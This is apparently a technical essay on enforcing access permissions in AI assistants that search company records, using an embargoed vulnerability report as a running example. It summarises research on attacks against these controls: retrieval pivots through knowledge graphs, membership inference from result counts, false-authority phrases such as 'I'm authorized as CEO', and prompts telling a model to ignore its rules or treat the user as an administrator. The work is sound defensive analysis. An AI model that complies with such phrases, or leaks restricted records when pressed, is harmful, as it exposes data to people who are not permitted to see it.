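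Coarse rules, though, can grant too much access even when nobody makes a mistake. The responder role, for example, gives Chen access to 19 more reports than necessary. Detailed rules make it possible to grant the right access, and companies have some good ways to catch errors in them.

Denying access by default protects records that no rule matches, but rules also have to treat a missing value as a failed condition. Suppose a developer replaces the "published" field with a publication date and allows access when that date is in the past. A report without a date should stay closed, but some programs treat an empty date as 1 January 1970. Every unpublished report would then match the rule, so the default wouldn't apply and everyone could read it.

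Automated tests can find errors of this kind, and RAND lists tests of the authorisation logic among OWASP's recommendations. The embargo rule depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether the report is public, whether it names the user, whether the end date is in the future and whether the device is managed. That gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a program can try all of them whenever someone edits the rule. A person has to write down the right answer for each combination, which is tedious. But anyone doing so for the case where the report is not public, the user is named, the end date has passed and the device is managed would probably have noticed the problem with 2 March.

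Tests of the rule can't detect a wrong name on a list, because the rule still works correctly on bad data. To catch such errors, the company can check every night who has access. Four users and 20 embargoed reports make 80 pairs, and before publication the rule should allow only one of them, Chen and the report on CVE-1900-0042. If the check finds two allowed pairs, someone should find out why.

A correct rule can still be too strict in an emergency. Suppose attackers are breaking into the payments servers at 02:00 on a Sunday, Ben is on duty, and Chen is asleep. An embargoed report may explain the attack, but Ben can't open it and doesn't know it exists. Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, would let Ben give a reason and ask for any embargoed report about the software on pay-03. The system would make him log in again, so that a stolen session token isn't enough, and then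 open only the matching report, for perhaps an hour. It would alert Chen and the head of security immediately and record everything Ben opened. Someone other than Ben would review the record on the next working day.

The log and the review discourage misuse but can't undo it, because by Monday Ben, or an intruder with Ben's security key, will already have read the report. The company can accept that risk for exposure records, because it owns the machines and can rush to fix them. A leaked embargoed report endangers everyone who uses the library, so the company should ask the maintainers in advance whether they will allow emergency access, and tell them whenever someone uses it. The company should also count how often people use emergency access. If the payments team uses it every week to read another team's exposure records, the team probably needs ordinary permission to read them.

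## Checking permissions before text reaches the model

The rules for CVE-1900-0042 protect the report only if the assistant applies them before any text enters the language model's context window, because a model can't disclose a record it never received. When Ana asks a question, the search program takes her identity from the login session, checks which records she may read, and passes only those to the model. It must not take her identity from the question, because Ana could then claim to be Ben and get access to the records he may read.

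A company could instead give the model all the data and instruct it not to reveal certain information to certain users, but then every answer depends on the model following those instructions. Xu and colleagues accept that alignment training and software that detects malicious instructions can reduce harm once text has reached the model. They argue that neither prevents someone from extracting private records, so a secure system also needs access control on the path to those records.

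The aim can be written as a comparison of two databases. Let D be the company's records, and let D′ be the same records after someone has changed or deleted a few that Ana may not read. For every question q that she might ask, the assistant should satisfy

P(answer | q, D) = P(answer | q, D′).

Computer scientists call the property in this formula non-interference. If it holds, deleting the embargoed report would not change the probability of any answer Ana might get. The formula uses probabilities because a model's output is partly random. Non-interference is stricter than keeping the report's text off Ana's screen, because it also rules out hints.

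### How passages lose their permissions

A record's permissions can get lost when the indexing program cuts it into passages. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the size of a passage as a compromise, since long ones bury the main point and short ones break up the meaning. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, used passages of 300 tokens (words or parts of words), each overlapping the last by 50. At that size, an embargoed report of 1,300 tokens becomes

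1 + (1,300 − 300) / 250 = 5

passages. The fourth might contain the steps for triggering the flaw and never mention an embargo. If the index holds only the text and its embedding, nothing marks that passage as restricted.

Each passage needs the identifier of its source record and a way to find that record's permissions. The program can copy the permissions into the index, which makes searches fast, or look them up in the access control system each time, which keeps them current. A sensible design uses the copies to narrow the search, then checks the few selected passages against the current permissions.

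Overlap between passages can expose restricted text when parts of a record have different permissions. If the public description comes just before the restricted reproduction steps, a passage that starts in the description may run 50 tokens into the steps. The program should split the record at the boundary between fields and leave no overlap there.

The embeddings need the same protection as the text. Mu and colleagues describe embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs the original data from the embeddings. An attacker who stole the embeddings but couldn't invert them could still run guesses such as "memory error in the payments library" through the same embedding model and see which stolen embeddings were close to the results.

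### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the assistant gives the model ten passages per question, and Ana isn't allowed to read eight of the ten closest to her question about urgent fixes. If the program filters after the search, it drops those eight and passes on the other two. The forbidden text never reaches the model, but Ana may notice that the answer to a question about her own servers is strangely thin. If the program filters first, it searches only the passages she is allowed to read and returns the ten closest.

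The short list breaks non-interference, because its length depends on records Ana can't read. An intruder with her login and no special skill could ask one question about each of the 12 outside libraries on the payments servers and note which question returns the fewest passages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in these systems, uses the term "membership inference attacks" for attempts like this to find out whether a particular item is in the data.

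Fetching extra passages before filtering may still leave too few readable results. Say 12 of the 80 exposure records concern payments machines, so Ana may read 912 of the 1,000 records, and count each record as one passage. If the forbidden records were spread evenly, she could read about nine of any ten results. But a question about urgent payments flaws is likely to match many of the restricted records. To be certain of ten readable results, the program would have to fetch 98 passages, which is ten more than the 88 she may not read. It could instead fetch more only when it runs short, but the longer wait would also hint that restricted records matched her question.

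Filtering first also has a drawback. Ana gets ten relevant passages and a confidently worded answer, with no sign that the most urgent flaw is missing, so she might conclude that her servers are safe. The company can print the same notice under every answer, for every user, saying that the answer covers only records the user may read. Because the notice never changes, it doesn't reveal whether any records were withheld from a particular answer.

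### What permission-aware search costs

With 1,000 records, filtering first adds almost no time, because the program can compare the question with every passage the user may read. In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) found that scanning a whole group of passages was faster than using an index until the group reached nearly 3,000 passages.

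Collections of a million passages need an index. A common type, called HNSW, links each embedding to similar ones. The search moves from link to link towards the question and keeps a shortlist of the closest candidates. If a user may read only one passage in 20, the shortlist has to be about 20 times as long to contain enough readable ones. Han and colleagues fitted a formula for the cost of a search on their own machine:

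cost = 0.0821 log₂ N + 0.1159 L + 2.311,

where N is the number of passages in the index and L is the length of the shortlist. Take a user who may read 50,000 passages out of a million. A search of a separate index of those 50,000, with a shortlist of 100, costs about 15.2. A search of the shared index, with a shortlist of 2,000, costs about 235.7, or more than 15 times as much.

Separate indexes use more storage instead, because the company has to store a passage once for every role that may read it. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on a million Wikipedia paragraphs with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. Its system starts with one shared index and moves roles into smaller, overlapping indexes where the speed gain best justifies the extra copies. The table compares storage and speed against a single shared index that the database filters after the search.

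| Pattern of permissions | Share the average user may read | Storage, one index per role | Storage, one index per combination of roles | HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hierarchy, one role each | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6× as fast with 1.4× storage |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3× as fast with 1.9× storage |
| Two layers of roles, up to 3 each | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | Over 2× as fast with about 3× storage |
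| Two layers of roles, up to 9 each | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | Little to gain |

The main result, six times the speed for 40% more storage, comes from the most orderly permission pattern. Permissions in real companies probably fall somewhere between that pattern and the random one, since people accumulate exceptions over the years.

Han and colleagues later improved on HoneyBee with VEDA, which groups passages by the exact set of roles that may read them and copies or merges these groups within a storage limit. VEDA first searches the groups that a user may read in full. It then often searches only briefly through groups that include passages the user may not read, because it already has ten close results. On three datasets, it was on average between 8.7 and 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee. The comparison may overstate VEDA's advantage, because the default limit was 10% extra storage, well below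 the 40% at which HoneyBee did best in its own tests.

Their accuracy results matter more to Ana. Recall is the share of the ten best readable passages that a search finds. When the questions resembled text the user could not read, recall fell to between 0.90 and 0.93 for both HoneyBee and a filtered shared index, while VEDA stayed at 0.99 or above. ACORN-1, which filters during the search, stayed below 0.40. Missing a passage doesn't leak anything, but the search could miss the exposure record for pay-03.

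A filtered shared index is better for people who are allowed to read most of the data. Han and colleagues switched to one whenever a user could read more than 80% of the data, as everyone in the running example can. Splitting the index would make more sense for a company with millions of exposure records and 40 teams that can each see only their own.

Separate indexes also limit the damage from a programming mistake. If a developer forgets the permission filter on a shared index, every user can search everything in it. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), OWASP warns that vector databases shared by several customers can leak data between them when access control and partitioning are inadequate. The 20 embargoed reports would make about 100 passages, few enough to store separately and scan in full when someone named on the reports runs a search.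 Storing them separately also keeps them out of the links between passages in the shared index, where they could slightly affect which other passages Ana's searches find.

Both systems are designed for permissions based on roles, and Han and colleagues leave attribute-based rules to future work. An index arranged by role doesn't show whether Chen is using a managed laptop, so the final check against the current rules has to cover that. With only ten passages to check, it should add little delay.

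### Revoked permissions, saved answers and memory

Copied permissions go out of date. If the index refreshes its copies at 02:00 every night and the maintainers take Chen off the embargo list at 10:00, the index still lists Chen as a permitted reader for another 16 hours. The final check prevents this from exposing embargoed text. An out-of-date copy can then only hide a passage from someone who has just gained access, which is inconvenient but safe.

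Deleting passages is harder than changing who may read them. Han and colleagues note that removing a role's entries from a shared index can cut the links between the remaining entries and force a full rebuild. Zhong and colleagues could update their smaller indexes in place, but once they had added more than a few roles, searches were slower than after a rebuild.

Saved answers can bypass the search and its permission filter. Running a large model costs money, so developers often store its answers and reuse them when someone asks the same question. Suppose Ben asks which payments servers still need urgent fixes, and the system correctly filters the search by his permissions and saves the reply. If Dana asks the same question five minutes later, she gets Ben's list without any check on whether she is allowed to see it.

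To prevent this, the system has to treat a saved answer as a restricted record. The general rule is that any text a model writes from records inherits the strictest permission among its sources, as Copilot's new documents inherit the strictest label. When permissions are lists of people, the strictest permission is whatever the lists have in common. For a text t written from sources s₁ to sₙ,

readers(t) = readers(s₁) ∩ readers(s₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(sₙ).

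An answer's sources are all the passages in the context window, including those it doesn't cite, because any of them may have affected its wording.

This rule can produce awkward results. Ana and Ben may read the exposure record for pay-03, and only Chen may read the embargoed report, so nobody may read a summary of both. Only Ben may read a weekly digest of all 80 exposure records. If Ana needs a digest too, the system should write a separate one from the payments team's records instead of cutting Ben's down. If one embargoed passage gets into a summary of 900 public advisories, the whole summary becomes embargoed. People will be tempted to override the rule if this happens often, so it works best when the system keeps restricted and public material apart from the start.

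The system should store the list of sources with each text and work out who may read the text whenever someone requests it. If it stored a list of readers instead, the summary would stay locked after the embargo ended, or stay open to Chen after the maintainers had withdrawn permission.

A conversation is derived text too. Earlier messages stay in the context window, so details of a report that Chen discussed at 14:00 could come up again at 16:00 without any search, even if Chen lost access at 15:00. The assistant has to recheck the sources of earlier messages and drop any message based on a source Chen can no longer access. Some assistants also save notes about a user for later conversations, and a note that Chen is investigating a particular library needs the same check. These checks stop an intruder with Chen's login from reading the report, though Chen may still remember it.

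Developers' logs are easy to overlook. A team may record the full context window for every question so that it can investigate bad answers. The logs then gradually build up a second copy of the restricted records, which anyone with access to the logs can read.

### When a permitted record links to a forbidden one

Some assistants add a knowledge graph, which records the things that documents mention, such as servers, libraries and people, and links each one to the passages that mention it. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several records. It also opens a way around the filter:

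1. The search finds the exposure record for pay-03, which Ana may read.
2. The program picks out the names in that record, including the library that the server uses.
3. It follows the links from the library to other passages that mention it.
4. One of those passages is from the embargoed report, and the program adds it to the context window.

If the program checks permissions only in the first step, the report gets through. Thornton calls this a retrieval pivot and measured how often it happens. The main test used 1,000 invented documents from four parts of a business, and a user from engineering with low clearance. Embedding search alone, with the permission filter applied first, never returned a forbidden item, but most questions returned one when the graph was added without a further check.

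| Documents | Questions that brought in a forbidden item | Forbidden items per question | After checking every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented business documents | 334 of 350 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron | 139 of 200 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 887 sections of US companies' annual reports | 17 of 200 | 0.4 | 0 |

No attacker had planted anything in these documents. In about half of the 334 cases, the link was something incidental, like a date or a sum of money, rather than a recognised shared name such as an employee or a supplier. A better embedding model raised the share of questions with a leak from 95.4% to 99.4%, apparently because more relevant passages mention more things to follow.

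These figures count passages that reached the model, not secrets in its answers. Thornton also examined the answers and found names from forbidden passages in them, at rates that varied considerably with the model and the documents.

The remedy is to check permissions again on every item the graph brings in. This check removes almost exactly the items that Thornton counts as leaks, so the zeros in the last column are unsurprising. The more useful findings are that the check added no measurable delay, with a median of about 27 milliseconds either way, but reduced the permitted items per question from 94 to 56. Shared items such as a supplier's name belong to no department, so they failed the check.

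Thornton suggests, but hasn't tested, a finer version that labels each shared item with the departments whose documents mention it and lets the search pass through items the user's department mentions. The search could then go through the library's name to other records about payments servers, but not to the embargoed report. All of this depends on correct labels. Leaks stayed at zero when Thornton scrambled up to 5% of the sensitivity labels, but the test didn't scramble the labels showing which department owned each document, and those prevented most of the leaks.

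The links themselves can be sensitive. Liu, Zhang and Wang, in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that systems with a graph may leak less of the original text but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract names and the relations between them. In a vulnerability assistant, a link between a library and an embargoed report could suggest that the library has an undisclosed vulnerability. The assistant should show a link only to someone who is allowed to read at least one record that states it.

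### What a filter can't stop

A filter enforces permissions as they are recorded. If someone files an embargoed report as a public advisory, any user's matching search will return it. An intruder who has taken over Ben's session can retrieve everything Ben is allowed to read.

Checking permissions also doesn't protect against instructions that an attacker may have planted in permitted text, or limit what a patient user can piece together from many permitted answers. Of the 56 papers on defences that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only two described defences designed to protect against attacks spread over many questions.

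Finally, a company might train its model on old reports so that it writes better ones, and the model may then repeat parts of them to a user whose search returned nothing restricted. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) tested whether adding retrieval makes this kind of leak worse, using attacks that build up over several messages. In eight of nine combinations of model and attack, retrieval reduced the leakage on average, and in the ninth it made essentially no difference. But the models still disclosed training data with retrieval on. A filter on the search can't remove text already in the model, so a company that wants to control who reads its embargoed reports shouldn't train a shared model on them.

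## Asking the model itself to keep secrets

A search filter keeps the report on CVE-1900-0042 out of the context window when Ana asks a question. Some designers instead show the model restricted text, or train it on that text, and rely on it to withhold the information from users who aren't authorised to see it. Researchers have tried four designs: a written instruction in the prompt, a second model that judges requests and answers, training the model to answer according to the user's role, and separately trained components for each permission level. The first three depend on what a model happens to produce, whereas an ordinary program can decide which of the separate components to switch on.

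### Rules written in the prompt

In the simplest design, the company adds a line to the assistant's standing instructions, such as "The user is Ana, who may not see embargoed reports." The model then answers Ana's question using everything in its context window, including that line and the embargoed report, and nothing outside the model checks the answer.

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested this design on databases. They took two public collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and invented four roles for each database. One role could read everything, one only some tables, one every table but only some columns, and one very little. The model received a question, the database's layout and the user's permissions, and had to write either a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, or a refusal. An ordinary program worked out the correct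 decision in each case.

They scored the refusals with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of refusals that were correct and R (recall) is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. A perfect score is 1. They also tested a two-step check and fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on examples of the desired behaviour. The table shows the scores without worked examples in the prompt.

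| Model | Spider: instruction only | Spider: second model checks | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: instruction only | BIRD: second model checks | BIRD: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

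Some of the mistakes were basic. In one case, a user who was allowed to see employees' names but not their salaries asked for average salaries, and the model wrote the query. Mistral 7B sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query.

These models, like those in the other experiments on refusals below, are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

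### A second model as judge

The two-step check caught the salary query. In this check, one model writes the query without regard to permissions. A second model then gets the query and the user's permissions, lists the tables and columns involved, and allows or denies the request.

The scores with a checker are almost the same in every row of the table, apparently because GPT-4o-mini did the checking whichever model wrote the query. When Mistral 7B did the checking, about half of its refusals were wrong. The two-step check wasn't always better. With worked examples in the prompts, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on Spider without a checker and 0.78 with one.

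All three designs did worse with long policies, which a company with 40 teams and three levels of sensitivity would have. Klisura and colleagues sorted the BIRD policies into short (averaging about 2,700 characters), medium and long (averaging about 22,700). Between short and long policies, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for the instruction, from 0.90 to 0.69 for the two-step check and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned model. They also report that the three designs wrongly allowed 19%, 33% and 40% of forbidden requests, respectively, under long policies. These rates are hard to reconcile with their report that the two-step check refused 97% of forbidden requests under the same policies, so the fall in F1 is probably the safer finding.

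The policies in this experiment were lists of SQL "GRANT" statements, which the database can enforce itself. A company could therefore let a model write the query and have the database run it with Ana's permissions. The database would always reject a query for a column she isn't allowed to read.

Documents are harder to police than database columns, and Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, tried judges on those. Their system describes each role in ordinary English and makes several checks:

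1. A model reads the question and decides which roles could properly ask it. If the user's role is not among them, the system blocks the question.
2. The search program adds the role to the question, which steers the search towards suitable documents.
3. The model writes an answer, and a smaller model checks that the documents support it.
4. The main model reads the answer and decides whether this role may see it.

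The test data were 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which each type of character may use only certain spells. A wizard who asked about a healing spell, for instance, should be refused. Of the 389 test questions, the system was supposed to block 261 and allow 128.

The best model made the right decision 85% of the time and had an F1 score of 89%. A plain filter that matched the user's role against each document's labels did better, with 91% and 93%. Blocking every question would have scored 67% and 80%, so the judges' results are less impressive than they look.

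Of the 261 questions that the system should have blocked, the judges caught 91% and missed about 23, while the plain filter caught 98% and missed about 5. Some of the filter's misses occurred because the spells are public, so the model could describe one from memory even when the search returned nothing about it. The comparison therefore somewhat understates the filter's advantage.

Lorenzo and colleagues argue that their design makes roles easier to change, since an administrator can edit a paragraph instead of relabelling documents. They concede that the gap may be unacceptable for classified documents, and they didn't measure the delay from the extra steps. Easier role changes have limited value for the vulnerability assistant, because an embargoed report already has a list of names, which is more exact than a paragraph describing the kind of person who might read it.

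### Training the model to respect roles

Fine-tuning is meant to train the model to check permissions itself, so that the company needn't explain the policy in every prompt. Almheiri and colleagues invented two organisations with 20 roles each and labelled every question with the lowest role allowed to ask it. They turned each question into four training examples, in which the model answers that role and its immediate superior but refuses a subordinate (or someone from another branch) and a role that doesn't exist. Each version of the data had 6,000 examples.

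The best accuracy was about 90%. The models refused nearly every request from an invented outside role, but were less reliable at refusing employees who asked for a colleague's material. On one dataset, the most accurate model refused 81% of those employee requests. It refused only 49% when the role's name was garbled, for example "1..2" instead of "1.2". An ordinary program would reject a garbled role because it wouldn't match any entry in the list.

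Users can also try to get past the training by claiming authority they don't have. Almheiri and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this:" to forbidden questions, although the software had already given the model the user's real role. One model handled 70% of these correctly, and 87% after training on similar tricks. In *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, the software subtly changes the wording of a query depending on who sent it, and the model learns to give sensitive information only when it detects the authorised pattern.

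Almheiri and colleagues did not test what happens when roles change after training. A company that created a new team might have to train the model again, whereas a role-based system needs only a few new entries.

### Permit: adjusting the model's internal state

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts its calculations while it writes. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates the list through a series of layers. The list has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models the paper uses.

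They first ran the same question and document with and without a permission rule in the prompt and compared the hidden states. The rule shifted the numbers in a fairly consistent way, and 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. Permit therefore learns a small set of permission-related directions and a separate adjustment within them for each permission level. In the more successful of its two versions, the adjusted state is

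h′ = h + αRᵀ(WRh + b − Rh).

Here h is the original hidden state and R extracts its permission-related part. W and b are numbers learned for one permission level, Rᵀ converts the change back to the full hidden state, and α sets the change's strength. The software selects W and b according to the user's permissions, so a user can't choose a different level by asking.

The test used medical-system records with four roles and four permission levels per role. The leakage columns show the share of answers that revealed restricted information. F1 here measures how accurately the answers gave the permitted information. ControlNet is an earlier method that also works on hidden states.

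| Method | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | Leakage, Qwen2.5-7B | F1, Llama | F1, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 17.7% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Sun and colleagues then told the Llama model to pretend that the user was an administrator, or to ignore its rules. Leakage rose to 14.0% with rules in the prompt and to 1.0% with Permit. Permit took at most 0.14 seconds longer per answer than rules in the prompt. Strengthening the adjustment beyond a moderate setting also suppressed permitted information.

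These results are much better than those from instructions alone, and Permit can give partial answers where many other methods can only answer or refuse. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that needs no fine-tuning. But in Permit's test, each permission level specified which data fields the user could see. If those fields are stored separately, a program can remove the forbidden ones before the model reads the record.

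### Why a company can't take back training data

Almheiri and colleagues taught their models when to refuse. A model trained on vulnerability reports also learns what the reports contain. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici warn in *DOMBA* that this information could reach people who don't have permission to see it. The company's usual access controls don't carry over into the trained model.

During training, a program repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A basic training step is

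wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ, xₜ),

where w is the full list of weights and xₜ is the text used at step t. L measures how badly the model predicts that text, ∇L shows how changing each weight would affect the error, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change.

Suppose a model trains on the report on CVE-1900-0042 at step 500. That step may change a large share of the weights very slightly, and thousands of later steps change the same weights again, so no particular group of weights holds the report. In the database, a program can check the field with Chen's name in it before opening the report, but a weight has no such field and reflects many documents with different owners.

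The company also can't subtract the report's effect from the weights later. Step 501 started from weights that step 500 had changed, and so on to the end, so leaving out the report would have altered every later step. To get the weights it would have had without the report, the company would have to retrain from step 500 or earlier. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* describes exact removal of training data as an open problem in deep learning. For fine-tuning data, it proposes avoiding the problem by putting examples in the prompt, where they are easy to delete, instead of training on them.

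Other methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested one called MaxEnt on knowledge of subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Further training on harmful data restored nearly all the ability the model was supposed to have lost, so they concluded that MaxEnt suppresses knowledge without removing it. An intruder who steals the model's weights can retrain it this way, which isn't possible by typing questions alone.

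If the maintainers take Chen off the embargo list at 10:00, the database can refuse Chen's next request for the report. A model trained on the report last month still contains whatever it learned, and it can't detect that Chen has lost permission unless something else supplies that information.

### Separate components for each permission level

A company can reduce this problem by keeping data with different permissions in different weights. The usual way is to freeze the original model and train a separate small add-on, called an adapter, on each group of records. An ordinary program then switches on only the adapters the user is allowed to use.

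Fleshman and Van Durme, in *AdapterSwap*, trained one adapter on pages from each of 21 websites and treated each site as a separate permission group. When a question arrives, their program ranks the adapters by relevance, excludes those the user may not use, and applies the best of the rest. They tested it by giving the model the first half of a document and measuring how well it predicted the second half. Their measure was perplexity,

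PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity with access to the right adapter | Perplexity without access |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
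| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The large gaps show that the adapters had learned the content of their websites. The protection comes from the design, because an adapter can't reveal the contents of a document it wasn't trained on. To delete a document, the company retrains only the adapter trained on it, which Fleshman and Van Durme found could take up to 80 times less compute than retraining on everything.

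*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise rule for this design. It defines a security domain as a set of records that require the same credentials. An answer follows the rule if the model produced it using only the general weights and the adapters trained on domains the user may access. An auditor can check this by looking at which adapters were active, without judging the wording of the answer.

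People often need several domains at once. Jayaraman and colleagues compared switching on several adapters together, merging them into one, and training a new adapter on the combined data. They measured how much more accurately the model answered questions when it used the right domains instead of the wrong ones. With two domains of general-knowledge questions, the difference was 20 percentage points for separate adapters, 18 for merged ones and 59 for a newly trained one. The first two differences were small because the adapters interfered with one another, not because access control failed. Training on combined data works best, but n domains have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, or 1,023 for ten domains. A company would train only the combinations its employees need, though there could still be many.

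This design suits embargoed reports badly. As with giving each report its own role, the company would need a separate adapter for each report, or about 162 a year. Each would be trained on a single document that a search program could simply fetch. *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs* (Grimes, Kuo and colleagues) describes a method that may need fewer resources. It isolates what a model learns from each document in a small set of weights, so that a program can include or exclude single documents for each question.

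How the program chooses the adapter also matters. *AC-LoRA* selects adapters by both permission and similarity to the question. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) ties each adapter to a secret key that appears in the prompt. Like a password, the key could be used by anyone who copies Chen's prompt. The system controls only which adapter is used, so if one adapter was trained on all 20 embargoed reports, Chen's key also gives access to the other 19.

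Roland and colleagues separate knowledge earlier, during the model's initial training. Their method, GRAM, adds a module for each sensitive subject and directs most of what the model learns about that subject into that module. Deleting a module left the model roughly as weak in the subject as one that had never trained on it. A single training run with four modules, including one for cybersecurity, produced 16 possible versions of the model. The largest model had 5 billion weights. Anthropic collaborated on the work but has not used the method in its products. GRAM could give Ben an assistant with detailed knowledge of exploits and Dana one without it, but it is too coarse to control which of them may read the record for pay-03.

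### Fifty tries at a 2% leak

A low leakage rate can still be dangerous because an intruder can ask again. Suppose the model has the embargoed report in its context window and reveals it in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance for each one. For 50 attempts,

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An intruder with Ana's login would therefore have about a 64% chance of getting the report, perhaps in under an hour.

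| Chance of a leak per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 78% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

To keep the risk below 1% over 50 attempts, the company would need a leakage rate of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A test must be large to establish a rate that low. If a model leaks nothing in 1,000 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time.

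The formula is best used as a rough warning, because real attempts aren't independent. Some models always give the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating a failed question achieves nothing. But an intruder can change the wording, and learn from each refusal which approaches look promising. The published leakage rates are also averages over many questions, so a particular report might be much easier or harder to extract than average.

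### Whether the model has to take part

Sun and colleagues argue that permissions should affect how the model uses information while it writes, as well as what it can read. Once restricted text is in the context window, the model may combine it with other material or infer something the user shouldn't know, and a check for forbidden phrases could miss this.

This argument seems right in some cases. Suppose Chen asks the assistant to draft a message asking the payments team to be available on Friday. Chen may read the report on CVE-1900-0042, so the search filter correctly lets it through, but Ana will receive the message. The draft might give the date without naming the library and still make the reason fairly obvious. A program could withhold the report from the assistant, but the assistant might need it to know which day to suggest. A model that adjusted its writing to Ana's permissions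 could help here, though Chen should still read the message before sending it.

Even so, a model's refusal isn't an access decision. When a program checks the embargo list, Ana gets the same result on her first request and her fiftieth, and an auditor can see which rule produced it. A model that refuses her once might answer the same request later. Jayaraman and colleagues consider probabilistic protection unsatisfactory for access control for much the same reason. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for Permit, and describe it as a way to strengthen existing access controls, not replace them.

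A sensible arrangement is to let ordinary programs grant access and let models only reduce it. The search filter removes everything that Ana may not read. A judge can then block an answer written from the remaining records, but it can't fetch a record that the filter withheld, so even a judge that performs badly can't give Ana more than the filter allowed. The judge adds delay and some wrong refusals, which could hold up Ben's repairs when a deadline is close.

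The judge is most useful when the filter's information is wrong. If someone has filed an embargoed report as a public advisory, the filter lets it through, but a judge that reads the answer might notice that it describes an unpublished flaw. If the judge catches 91% of such answers, as Lorenzo and colleagues' judges did with forbidden questions, it will probably miss at least one of ten independent requests (1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61). The company can do much better by treating the first block as an alarm and correcting the label before the next request. The report then leaks only if the judge misses the first answer, a 9% chance.

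## Agents that act for a user: delegated authority and prompt injection

The search filter applies Ana's permissions because the search program takes her identity from the login session. The filter doesn't cover the agent's other tools. If the company adds a tool that queries the exposure database through the assistant's own account, the database will check that account's permissions rather than Ana's. Anyone who can get the agent to request the exposure records could then obtain all 80.

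### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is led into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler could write to a protected folder, but its users could not. One user told it to save some output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and it overwrote the billing records. The system had checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but not whether the user was.

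The vulnerability assistant has the same weakness on a larger scale, because its own account can read all 1,000 records. An agent that acts with its user's authority can read only the records that user may read.

| User | Records within reach, assistant's own account | Records within reach, user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,000 | 912 |
| Ben | 1,000 | 980 |
| Chen | 1,000 | 901 |
| Dana | 1,000 | 900 |

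The company could keep the powerful account and put a permission check in each tool, as it did with the search program, but this fails if a developer forgets a check. If each request carries Ana's authority instead, the database applies her permissions whichever tool sent the request.

The crudest way to do this is to give the agent Ana's session token. The agent could then do anything Ana can, at every service that accepts the token, until her session ends.

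### Exchanging a login for a narrower token

OAuth is a family of standards for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to trade one token for another that does less. Suppose Ana asks the agent to open a repair ticket for every unpatched payments server:

1. When Ana logs in, the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the assistant's software a token that names her.
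2. Before querying the exposure database, the software sends the authorisation server Ana's token and another that identifies the assistant. It names the database as the target and asks for permission to read records.
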